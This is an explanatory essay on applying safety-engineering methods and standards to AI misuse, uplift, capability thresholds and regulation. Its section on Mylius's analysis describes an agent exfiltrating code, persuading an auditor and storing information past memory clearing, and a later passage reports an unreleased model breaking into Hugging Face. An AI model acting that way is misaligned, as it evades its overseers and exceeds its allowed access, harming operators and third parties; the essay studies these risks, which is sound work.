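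The analysts then check each control action for four ways it could be unsafe. The computer might not brake when the aircraft is rolling down the runway after landing. It might brake when it shouldn't, as during take-off. It might brake too late after touchdown, or stop braking before the aircraft has slowed enough. Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete, but an analyst can still miss a context in which an action is unsafe.

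Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios that explain why an unsafe control action might happen, or why the system might not carry out a safe one. On a wet runway, for example, the wheels can slide over the water and turn slowly. The sensors correctly report low wheel speed, so the computer's process model shows an aircraft still in the air, and the computer does not brake. Another scenario might involve a broken sensor, so the method also covers faults. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) used STPA to look for triggering conditions in the sense of ISO 21448. Of 103 scenarios, 55 could involve a triggering condition. The rest were mainly faults and failures in control units and networks, which ISO 26262 covers.

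According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA has found everything that older methods found, and more, in every comparison. This claim warrants some caution because Leveson developed the method and their handbook cites presentations at MIT's own workshops as evidence. A more fundamental difference is that basic STPA, unlike the IEC and ISO methods, doesn't estimate probabilities. It is a worst-case method, so analysts list an unsafe control action even if a safeguard already exists to catch it.

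### Mylius's analysis of an AI agent

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a frontier model. Mylius notes that the leading AI companies say they identify hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic procedure. In his example, a company uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, for its own research. The agent can read and write the company's code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Mylius lists eighteen hazards and analyses one, in which the agent sends confidential code to outsiders.

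The control structure includes the staff who can shut the agent down, the software that passes it tasks and clears its memory between them, the programs that check its work, and a human auditor who examines anything suspicious. Mylius traced four unsafe control actions to possible causes. In one scenario, the staff notice an attempt to send code out but delay the shutdown because the company is rushing to finish its research. In another, the command to clear the agent's memory fails and nothing in the system checks whether it worked. In a third, the agent persuades the auditor to approve work that he would otherwise have found suspicious. The agent can also keep information in ordinary files, which remain after its memory is cleared.

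Mylius compared these with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, which Korbak and colleagues had sketched for the same set-up. STPA made explicit several causes that the sketch had not addressed, including organisational ones such as security staff without the authority to insist on a shutdown. This is useful, but it's a rather weak test of the method, because Korbak and colleagues had not meant their sketch to be exhaustive and nobody gave a second analyst the same time to think about the problem without STPA. Mylius says that other systematic methods might have found much the same things, and he recommends a trial on a real system with the developer's help.

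Some of the danger in Mylius's example comes from competence, since an agent must be fairly persuasive to change an auditor's mind. But the agent is still doing something its operators don't want, and its user is an employee with ordinary research to do. Mylius avoids the word "accident" to leave room for deliberate misuse, but he does not work through a case in which the user wants the harm.

### STPA applied to a malicious user

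The question about the busy building is such a case. The loss is that people in the building die. The developer's safeguards can be the controller, and the process they control is the model's conversation with a user. The control action is blocking that user. The feedback is the text of the request, the earlier conversation and whatever the developer knows about the account.

| How the control action is unsafe | What happens |
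|---|---|
| The safeguards don't block | A person planning an attack gets the answer |
| The safeguards block when they shouldn't | A visitor who wants to avoid the queue, or a guard planning his rounds, gets no answer |
| The safeguards block too late | The attacker has already read the answer |
| The safeguards stop blocking too soon | The developer restores the attacker's account while he is still planning |

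The unsafe action in the first row has several possible causes. The classifier might have crashed, or its rules might cover only requests that mention weapons. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts who deal with security to ask how an adversary could fake, block or tamper with the feedback. An attacker who pretends to be a security guard is faking feedback, but one who only asks when the building is busy isn't interfering with anything. The safeguards receive his request accurately, and it looks the same as everyone else's. This case fits the entry in the handbook's list of causes for necessary feedback that does not exist.

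That finding is more useful than "no fault found" because the developer can use it to decide what to look for. If the same user had asked about guns earlier in the conversation, those questions might supply the missing feedback. If nothing supplies it, the developer can withhold such answers from everyone, which would be absurd for opening hours but may be reasonable for instructions on making a pathogen. The analyst can also examine the next level up, where the company's staff control the safeguards. A control action may be missing there, such as the alert that the widow in the Florida case says ChatGPT should have sent.

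In the diagram, the attacker seems to fit better outside the system boundary, which Leveson and Thomas draw around the parts that designers have some control over. He is then part of the worst-case environment, like the wind that carries radioactive material from a damaged power station towards a city. He could also be a controller, since he gives the model instructions and reads its replies. But STPA attributes a controller's unsafe actions to broken equipment, bad rules, unsafe instructions from elsewhere or a mistaken view of the situation, and an attacker who understands the situation correctly and wants the loss to happen may have none of these.

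### Whether either method finds the hazard

ISO 21448 does not identify the hazard that arises when a function does exactly what its designers specified and a user wants to cause harm with it. Its loose definitions might cover this case, but its scope excludes deliberate abuse, and its procedures are designed to find conditions under which a system performs too poorly. An engineer who applied them to a language model would find questions that the model answers wrongly.

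STPA can find this hazard because it counts as a loss anything that stakeholders find unacceptable, and the people in the building are stakeholders even if the user wants them dead. Slides on the method from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, explicitly include intentional losses. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapted STPA to AI systems, reports unsafe control actions that came from design decisions or misuse, with no technical failure.

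However, STPA counts a state as a hazard only if the designers never want the system to enter it. Leveson and Thomas reject "aircraft in flight" because an aircraft has to fly to be useful, much as *Definitions and Terminology* excludes the ordinary consequences of intended operation. By the same rule, "the model has information about when buildings are busy" is not a hazard. "The system gives a person planning an attack the times when a building is busy" is a hazard, but it describes a failure to control who gets the answer and treats the model's ability to answer as part of the process being controlled.

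*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets the constraint that a system's safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. If they don't, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Under this constraint, a developer who replaces a model with a more capable one without changing the safeguards may have created a hazard, even though every part works at least as well as before. But to apply the constraint, the developer has to find out what the model can do and decide how strong a safeguard each ability needs.

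## Capability itself as the source of harm

Harm from competence occurs because a model performs a task well. If poorer performance would have made the harm less likely or less severe, the harm comes at least partly from competence. By this test, competence contributed to the harm in the attack on the busy building but not in the collision in the low sun.

### Uplift

Uplift measures how much a model contributes to such harm. If $S$ is the event that a person achieves a harmful end, then

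$$U = P(S \mid \text{with the model}) - P(S \mid \text{without the model})$$

Suppose a novice's chance of carrying out a certain attack is 1% without the model and 3% with it. The uplift is 2 percentage points, though the chance has tripled. An expert whose chance rises from 60% to 66% gets an uplift of 6 points, though that chance has grown by only a tenth. Researchers often report the ratio instead of the difference, so readers have to check which one a claim refers to. Neither figure includes the number of novices or experts who would try, so risk modelers have to estimate that separately.

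The uplift also depends on what counts as success. A model might help an attacker kill more people even if the attacker would have succeeded without it. In that case, the uplift is zero if any attack counts as a success, but it may be large if only attacks that kill at least a hundred people count.

It is harder to choose what to assume the person would use instead of the model, which might be a search engine, a library or another company's model. If the comparison includes other companies' models, ten companies could each release an equally dangerous model and truthfully claim an uplift of zero, because the attacker could have used one of the other nine. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) avoids this in one of its thresholds by comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and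 colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

### Capability, propensity and access

Capability is what a model can do, propensity is what it tends to do, and access is who can use it and with which tools. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which is guidance for companies that must comply with European law, uses much the same division. It calls the third element "affordances" and includes in it the computing power available to a model, the amount of human oversight and the number of users.

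The lists of propensities and capabilities show how far this approach is from fault analysis. The propensities include inventing facts and performing unreliably, which a functional safety engineer would recognise as failures. But the capabilities include planning over long periods, using software tools, learning new tasks and persuading people, most of which a company could advertise as strengths.

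CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI built the model to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated as high severity. Mozilla has begun to release fixes. OpenAI said the model also helped its researchers write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for 948 flaws in Linux. A criminal could use the same ability to break into computers, so OpenAI offers the model, without reducing its capability, only to selected customers who do authorised security work.

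Training a model to refuse changes its propensity but may leave its capability intact, and a jailbreak can make that capability accessible again. If a model only refuses during a test, the test therefore reveals little about what an attacker could get from it. Samwald and colleagues tell companies to test the version of a model with the fewest safeguards and to use at least as much skill as an attacker would in drawing out its abilities. Even then, the result is better treated as a minimum estimate of the model's capability, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model. Companies must allow a safety margin for such improvements.

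A capable model can cause harm even when no user wants it to. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in required capability, a propensity to do something OpenAI did not want, and a route to the outside. The uplift formula doesn't fit this case well, since nobody was using the model to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has since restructured its research systems to cut models off from the internet during training. OpenAI relies most on containment at that stage because that is when it is least certain how a model will behave.

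### Capability in European law

The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as Guide 51 does, as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. It then makes capability the source of "systemic risk", which it defines as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A systemic risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through effects on such things as health, safety and fundamental rights.

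The Act's definition of systemic risk does not require a fault. The same article mentions malfunction in its definitions of a safety component and a serious incident, so the drafters had the concept available. The Act also uses "systemic" more broadly than the classification by Bengio and colleagues, which puts malicious use in a separate category. Under the Act, helping someone make a biological weapon can be a systemic risk.

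The definition of high-impact capabilities is relative to other models. On a literal reading, a model could leave the class because other companies had released more capable ones, even though it would still be as useful to an attacker as before. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* describes systemic risk in more absolute terms, as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators can use benchmarks and other technical tools to decide whether a model has high-impact capabilities. They can also presume that it does if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. This threshold uses computation as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, so it measures harm only indirectly. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs of the groups that wrote the Code of Practice expected the duties to fall on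 only about 5 to 15 companies and doubted that the computing threshold would stay suitable for long.

Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For the weapons and cyber risks, Samwald and colleagues ask whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people or increases the damage they could do. This is uplift in both senses above. Samwald and colleagues suggest several tests, including studies of human uplift.

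The companies must also define measurable risk tiers in advance in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities or estimates of risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes the Code partly because existing practice typically estimates only what a model can do and not the risk it creates. The Code requires a separate estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but a score such as "moderate" is enough, and that would be of little use to a reactor engineer who had to set a failure target.

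Two other provisions treat low capability as evidence of safety. A company may do less testing on a new model if, among other conditions, its benchmark scores are no higher than those of a model already judged acceptable. A company also need not protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing. These rules make sense only if the danger comes from what the model does well, unlike the danger from brakes, which comes from their working poorly.

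### Company thresholds

AI companies took this approach before the Code existed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies and identifies capability thresholds as a common element. These thresholds are levels at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, sets one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Another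 threshold covers models that could commit sabotage, and it depends on the model's abilities, how much people rely on it, and what it has access to.

Anthropic has changed the thresholds less than the promises it attached to them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

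OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities and AI self-improvement. It rates a capability High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at this level for the first time.

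*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that the framework did not yet specify responses to Critical capabilities. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds for those capabilities.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google's explanation that at these levels, models may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". The levels cover harmful manipulation, among other areas. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) introduced a further set of "tracked" levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an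 outside analysis, considers this an improvement but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

The phrase "absent mitigation measures" means that Google rates a model as if its safeguards were off. The reactor engineer similarly estimates how often the vessel would kill a worker without a safety function. Regulators who classify chemicals and pathogens also rate what these can do before considering how they are contained.

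But the reactor engineer then compares her estimate with a tolerable risk, such as one death in 5,000 years, and most of the AI policies don't define a limit that precisely. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. The reviewers scored only written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than it has promised, and at least Anthropic and Google have revised their policies since. Still, Anthropic's current policy uses the phrase "significantly help", which is also hard to measure. To avoid this vagueness, experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025)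 recommended quantitative risk tiers, which make clear how a hazardous capability relates to expected harm.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Language models do well on written biology tests, but a person still has to carry out the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help with that. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet. One group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the researchers blocked the other group from using such models. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use,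 and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was success at three tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA and made a harmless virus of a kind that researchers use to carry genes. Of the 77 people with access to the models, 4 completed all three (5.2%). Of the 76 without it, 5 did (6.6%). The measured uplift was therefore slightly negative, at

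$$U = 5.2\% - 6.6\% = -1.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

With so few successes, that number means little by itself. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the 6.6% figure is accurate, that range corresponds to anything from a decrease of about 5 percentage points to an increase of about 11. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks were much harder than expected. They had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at the rates they observed.

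Some of the other results favour the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Participants with models also finished that task about six days sooner. Across four tasks, the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis that pooled all five tasks, success was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after low success rates had weakened their planned one, so it deserves less weight.

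The effect was small partly because the models made mistakes. When participants asked for help assembling DNA, the models frequently gave them the wrong sequences and materials. A functional safety engineer would call this a malfunction, and correcting it would improve the product. But the errors may have protected against misuse, since correcting them would also increase the uplift for anyone who wanted to make something dangerous.

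The trial is good evidence that AI models with strong test scores did not turn novices into virologists in 2025. It does not show that a biological attack was any more or less likely. Real projects would be harder, because the participants didn't have to buy equipment or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate exercises. But an attacker might have more training, more time or a newer model, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Some companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out serious help to novices. The trial can't rule that out either, because its results are compatible with a 2.6-fold increase.

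### Tests of cyberattack capability

In cybersecurity, testers can let a model carry out the attack itself. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes tests on a simulated company network, with the attack divided into 32 steps from first exploration to full control. With the same limit on computing, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Allowing ten times as much computing improved results by up to 59%, which is a reason to treat a measured capability as a minimum. In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

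This is direct evidence of a capability and of how fast it grew, but less direct evidence of harm, because no security staff were defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The test also had no human comparison group, so it measured what a model can do alone, not how much it adds to what a criminal could already do.

OpenAI's reports about its own models involve more realistic targets, since the flaws in Firefox and Linux were in software that people use every day. But an exploit that works on one computer is not yet a successful attack on a defended organisation, and as far as anyone knows, the developers heard about these flaws before attackers did. OpenAI also describes Astra's abilities as what the model can do "with the right tools and access", so the rating alone doesn't show how likely an attack is.

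### The objection that AI often does not work

Some researchers think this focus on capability is misplaced. Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that deployed AI systems often don't work, and that scholars, journalists and policymakers tend not to ask whether they do. If a hospital buys software that misses half its cases of sepsis, debating how powerful the software is helps the seller more than the patients. Regulators can also address such failures with more ordinary remedies than dangerous capabilities need, such as requiring evidence that a product works and acting against false claims about it.

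Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, extend the criticism to AI safety itself. They contend that AI companies and some safety organisations, helped by fears of speculative catastrophes and an arms race, have replaced established safety methods with loosely defined ones. They argue that this has weakened standards, especially for military systems, which they say should meet the same requirements for proven reliability as other defence equipment.

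The novice trial gives this side some support. Participants got less help from the models than benchmarks had suggested, partly because the models made errors. Also, much of the evidence for dangerous capabilities comes from companies that benefit if customers believe their models are powerful.

However, unreliability protects people less from an attacker than it harms an ordinary user. A hospital needs software that works almost every time, whereas an attacker may need only one success. If a model completes an attack with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

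$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At the three-in-ten success rate from the simulated network, five tries would give an 83% chance of at least one success. A hospital would reject software that worked only three times in ten, but a criminal might accept it. The calculation somewhat overstates the attacker's chances, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders and tries that fail for the same reason are not independent. It also applies better to computer attacks than to laboratory work. Participants in the biology trial could try each task as often as they liked, and few of them finished.

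The capabilities are also less hypothetical than they were in 2022. Mozilla, another organisation with its own reasons to judge a flaw's severity accurately, accepted the Firefox flaws as serious. Regulators can address such abilities without neglecting defective products, since they can require proof that hospital software works and also restrict who may use a model that writes exploits. But regulators with limited staff may not do both, and Raji and colleagues could reasonably point out that regulators tend to assign staff to spectacular dangers first.

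This reply doesn't answer Khlaaf and West's point about standards. Aviation and nuclear regulators can specify the failure rates they will accept, while AI companies' thresholds describe an ability without specifying how much additional harm is tolerable, so even a company that measured uplift perfectly would have no agreed number to compare it with.

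## Foreseeable misuse in safety standards and deliberate misuse of AI models

Most of the companies' capability thresholds describe what a model could do for someone who intends harm. Safety standards also deal with people who use a product in ways its maker did not intend, but these people are usually in a hurry, careless or very young. The standards call such use "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The usual definition does not mention motive, so it might seem to cover an attacker who uses a chatbot. Whether it does depends on the standard, and sometimes on how literally an engineer reads it.

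### The press guard and the climbing child

ISO/IEC define reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Suppose a guard on a metal press keeps the worker's hands away from the moving parts, but opening and closing it adds 4 seconds to every piece. If he makes 900 pieces in a shift, removing the guard saves him an hour. The supplier forbids this in the manual, but anyone who has worked in a factory could predict that he would do it.

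ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, has almost the same definition, with "designer" in place of "supplier". The examples in Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), an identical national edition, include carelessness, reflexes when something goes wrong, pressure to keep the machine running, taking the "line of least resistance", and the behaviour of children. Engineers must consider why people might defeat a protective measure, for instance because it slows production or is difficult to use. A guard that opens quickly may therefore protect a worker better than a stronger one that the worker removes.

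ISO/IEC tell designers to account for predictable user behaviour, though they concede that many suppliers may feel a user who behaves this way isn't using the product as intended. Designers should first try to make the product itself less dangerous, then add guards, and only then rely on instructions. Even a well-designed guard can fail or be "violated", and users may ignore the instructions.

The worker and the child are also the people most likely to be hurt, and neither wants to be. Warnings and training depend on this. A worker who understands that the press can crush his hand has a reason to leave the guard on, but a warning gives an attacker no reason to stop, and one that explains how a product can kill may even help him. This may be partly why safety standards seldom consider attackers. ISO/IEC's guide on child safety, for example, would lead a furniture designer to consider a toddler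 who climbs on a chair and falls, but it gives no guidance on preventing intentional harm such as child abuse.

### Intentional misuse in medical devices and the AI Act

The definition of *reasonably foreseeable misuse* changed little between 1999 and 2014. Electropedia's 2013 entry keeps the 1999 definition, in which misuse "may result" from predictable behaviour. ISO/IEC's 2014 guide uses "can result", which probably makes no practical difference.

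ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, includes a note in its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". The definition is reproduced in *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a glossary entry from ISS, Serbia's standards institute. A person can misuse something intentionally without intending harm, as the press worker does when he takes off the guard. The note establishes that misuse by someone who knowingly ignores the instructions can be foreseeable, but it doesn't settle whether the definition also covers misuse by someone who wants to hurt people.

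Medical-device engineers have a separate term, "abnormal use", for worse behaviour. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, lists sabotage, gross negligence and intentional disregard of safety information as examples, along with a hospital technician who turns off a respirator's alarms to stop them going off needlessly. Johner puts this technician in the same category as a saboteur, although the press worker, whom machine designers have to plan for, also disables a protection for much the same reason, convenience.

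Article 3(13) of the EU's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of an AI system that does not accord with its intended purpose, but which may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The reference to other systems is new, and it means that misuse need not involve a human misuser. For example, one company's AI agent might send requests to another company's system that was not meant to receive them. The Act also replaces "readily predictable" with "reasonably foreseeable". This makes the definition somewhat circular and may also broaden it, since a developer who makes an effort can foresee some things that are not readily predictable.

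The Act's definition does not require the user to act lawfully or in good faith. However, it depends on the system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model's purpose is so broad that few tasks fall outside it. The developer meant the model to answer questions such as when a building is busy. The attacker's use is a misuse because of his purpose, which the developer can forbid in its terms of service but often cannot see.

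### Feature abuse and the false hand

A working group of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC tried to define the limits of foreseeable misuse. Its paper, *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), restricts the term to lawful use in good faith, including use that the user knows departs from the instructions. It classes other misuse as "abuse". Use is abuse if the manufacturer could not reasonably have anticipated it. It is also abuse if the user is fully aware that it is unlawful, even if the manufacturer anticipated it. Manufacturers do not need to consider abuse, except in some areas such as security.

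The lawfulness test gives odd results if applied literally. Drivers who speed usually know that it is unlawful, but a carmaker that ignored speeding would be ignoring one of the most predictable things drivers do. The working group was probably thinking more of bad faith than of minor offences. It offered its paper as a common understanding of the terms and as possible material for a revision of ISO/IEC's guide, not as a standard.

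ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for dangers that arise without a fault, draws a similar boundary. It covers foreseeable misuse, which the final draft divides into two kinds. Direct misuse can itself lead to hazardous behaviour, as might happen if a driver switched on a motorway steering assistant in a crowded town. Indirect misuse leaves the driver unable to control the car when it behaves hazardously, perhaps because he is watching a film. ISO's published scope excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

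Some cars that can steer themselves check that the driver is still holding the wheel. In the final draft's example of feature abuse, the driver attaches something that the sensor mistakes for a hand. A driver might do this to watch a film without interruption. If the steering assistant then steers towards a cyclist, this driver is no more ready to take over than one who watched a film without fooling any sensor, but only the second driver's behaviour counts as foreseeable misuse.

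This is hard to reconcile with ISO 12100, which requires engineers to consider a user's incentive to defeat a protective measure. The driver with the false hand is taking the line of least resistance, like the press worker. The cyclist is in the same danger even if a driver who goes to that much trouble deserves the blame. A carmaker may not be able to anticipate every trick, but once drivers are known to use one, it can at least look for a better sensor.

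### Malevolent action in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 goes further than ISO 21448. Clause 7.4.2.3 of Part 1, which *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reproduces, requires engineers to look for hazards even under malevolent action, using "shall", the verb that marks a requirement in a standard. The clause therefore implies that malevolent action can be reasonably foreseeable, which the CEN and CENELEC paper denies for unlawful misuse.

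If engineers find that a security threat is reasonably foreseeable, IEC 61508 only recommends that they carry out a threat analysis. A note refers them to IEC 62443, a series of standards on protecting industrial control systems. If they identify threats, IEC 61508 also recommends a vulnerability analysis, which looks for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Its scope states that it does not set requirements for security policies or services. The chapter criticizes the standard for requiring no specific action to improve cybersecurity. IEC 61511, a related standard for process plants such as refineries, does require a security risk assessment.

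The chapter uses the example of the overheating reactor to describe three ways an intruder can undermine a plant's safety. He can create a hazard by letting in too much reactant. He can make a known hazard more frequent, so that the reactor overheats every day instead of once a year. And he can disable the safety function, for instance by blocking the signals from the temperature sensors. The second method shows how much a safety calculation can depend on the absence of attackers. With 365 times as many overheatings, the average probability of failure on demand in the earlier example would have to fall from 0.002 to about 0.000005, which is below the lowest target IEC allows for a single electronic safety system.

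In each case the intruder interferes with the plant or its controls. An engineer could list the attacker's question about the busy building as a malevolent action, but in the vulnerability analysis she would look for a break-in or tampering with the model and find neither.

### Harm to third parties

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) is the source of the short definition that Zhao adopted, in which safety concerns harm from the system to its environment and security concerns harm from the environment to the system. The definition works well for a safety problem such as a broken brake and for a security problem such as the theft of a company's files. It also works when the two are combined, as when a hacker disables a train's brakes and the train hits someone. One team of engineers can work on keeping the hacker out while another makes sure that the train stops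 if he gets in.

The definition does not fit the person who asks about the busy building, because he leaves the model undamaged and attacks the people in the building himself. A security team looking for an intrusion and a safety team looking for a malfunction could both truthfully report that they found nothing to fix.

The attack can be classed under safety or security, depending on how each term is defined. Bloomfield and Rushby want "safety" to cover any unintended consequence that harms a system's environment, including consequences that "rogue users" initiate. This definition covers the attack if "unintended" means unintended by the developer. Zhao lists foreseeable misuse among the sources of safety risk but assigns people who abuse a system to security. The attack fits under security only if security includes protecting outsiders from the system as well as protecting the system itself.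 A jailbreak fits more easily because the attacker defeats a protective measure, though even then the main victims may be people who have never used the model.

Zhao describes an approach in which safety and security teams keep their separate methods but exchange information at agreed points. For a language model, they would also need to agree on who handles a harmful request from a customer with an ordinary account, though which team handles it matters less than whether one of them does.

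### NIST's guidance on misuse risk

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also called NIST AI 800-1, deals with such customers directly. It offers voluntary guidance, mainly for companies that develop large general-purpose models. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which says it revised a July 2024 draft in response to comments from more than 70 experts. The January 2025 version is only a second public draft. Digital Policy Alert's technology policy tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, shows that the consultation closed on 15 March 2025 and lists no final version.

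The draft defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm, and it excludes accidents. It also separates unauthorised access, such as a thief copying the model's weights, from unauthorised use, such as a customer with a legitimate account jailbreaking the model or using it for something the terms of service forbid. The attacker who asked about the building would fall under unauthorised use if the terms forbid planning violence.

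Before training a model, the developer should forecast its abilities, using evidence from similar models already on the market. It should then write "threat profiles" that each identify who might misuse the model, what tasks they would have to complete, which of those the model could help with, and what harm would follow. For example, a criminal gang extorting a hospital would have to find a flaw in its software, write an exploit, get into the network and encrypt the patient records. The model might help with the first two tasks. A hostile government could use the same ability to shut down a power grid, so hostile governments need their own profile.

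For each profile, the developer estimates the likelihood and impact of the harm, given the tools attackers already have. It then chooses safeguards and tests whether people can get past them. If it still can't adequately manage the risk, it should consider changing or delaying the release. This process is much like ISO/IEC's procedure for ordinary products, which is to identify the users and how they will use or misuse the product, find the hazards, estimate the risk, and reduce it until it is tolerable. The main difference is that the developer also considers users who want to cause the harm.

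The institute admits that this is difficult. A general-purpose model has so many uses that developers will overlook some of the harmful ones, and testers cannot safely or ethically imitate everything an attacker might do. Many kinds of harm also require things other than a model, such as equipment and materials, and controls on those may matter more than anything the developer does.

### Four users

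Four cases show how far the definitions differ. A student copies a laboratory procedure from a chatbot without checking it, and a mistake in the procedure causes an acid burn. A curious tester uses a jailbreak to see whether the model will explain how to make an explosive, but does not want to make one. A fraudster has the model write messages that seem to come from a bank. A weapons builder wants help growing a pathogen. The ISO 21448 column is an analogy, since that standard covers only vehicles.

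| User | ISO/IEC's definition, read literally | CEN and CENELEC paper | ISO 21448, by analogy | NIST AI 800-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless student | Foreseeable misuse | Foreseeable misuse | Foreseeable misuse | Excluded as an accident |
| Curious tester | Foreseeable misuse if such testing is common | Unclear | Feature abuse | Unauthorised use, but without intent to harm |
| Fraudster | Foreseeable misuse if lost money counts as harm | Abuse | Feature abuse | Deliberate misuse |
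| Weapons builder | Depends on whether such rare behaviour is "readily predictable" | Abuse | Feature abuse | Deliberate misuse |

The student is the only one all three sets of safety rules clearly cover. She resembles the press worker, except that she trusted the product too much, while the press worker found it a nuisance.

The tester is harder to classify. Omron, which makes industrial robots, considers a scenario in which someone tampers with a robot's sensor. Because this would not save the person any time or effort, Omron attributes it to curiosity or a prank and concludes that it is not reasonably foreseeable misuse. That may be right for a factory robot, but people often try to jailbreak chatbots for these reasons. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends paying outsiders who find weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and a company that does so can hardly claim that it didn't expect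 anyone to look for them. The tester could also cause harm unintentionally by publishing a working jailbreak that the weapons builder then uses. The institute tells developers to account for this possibility when they assess risk.

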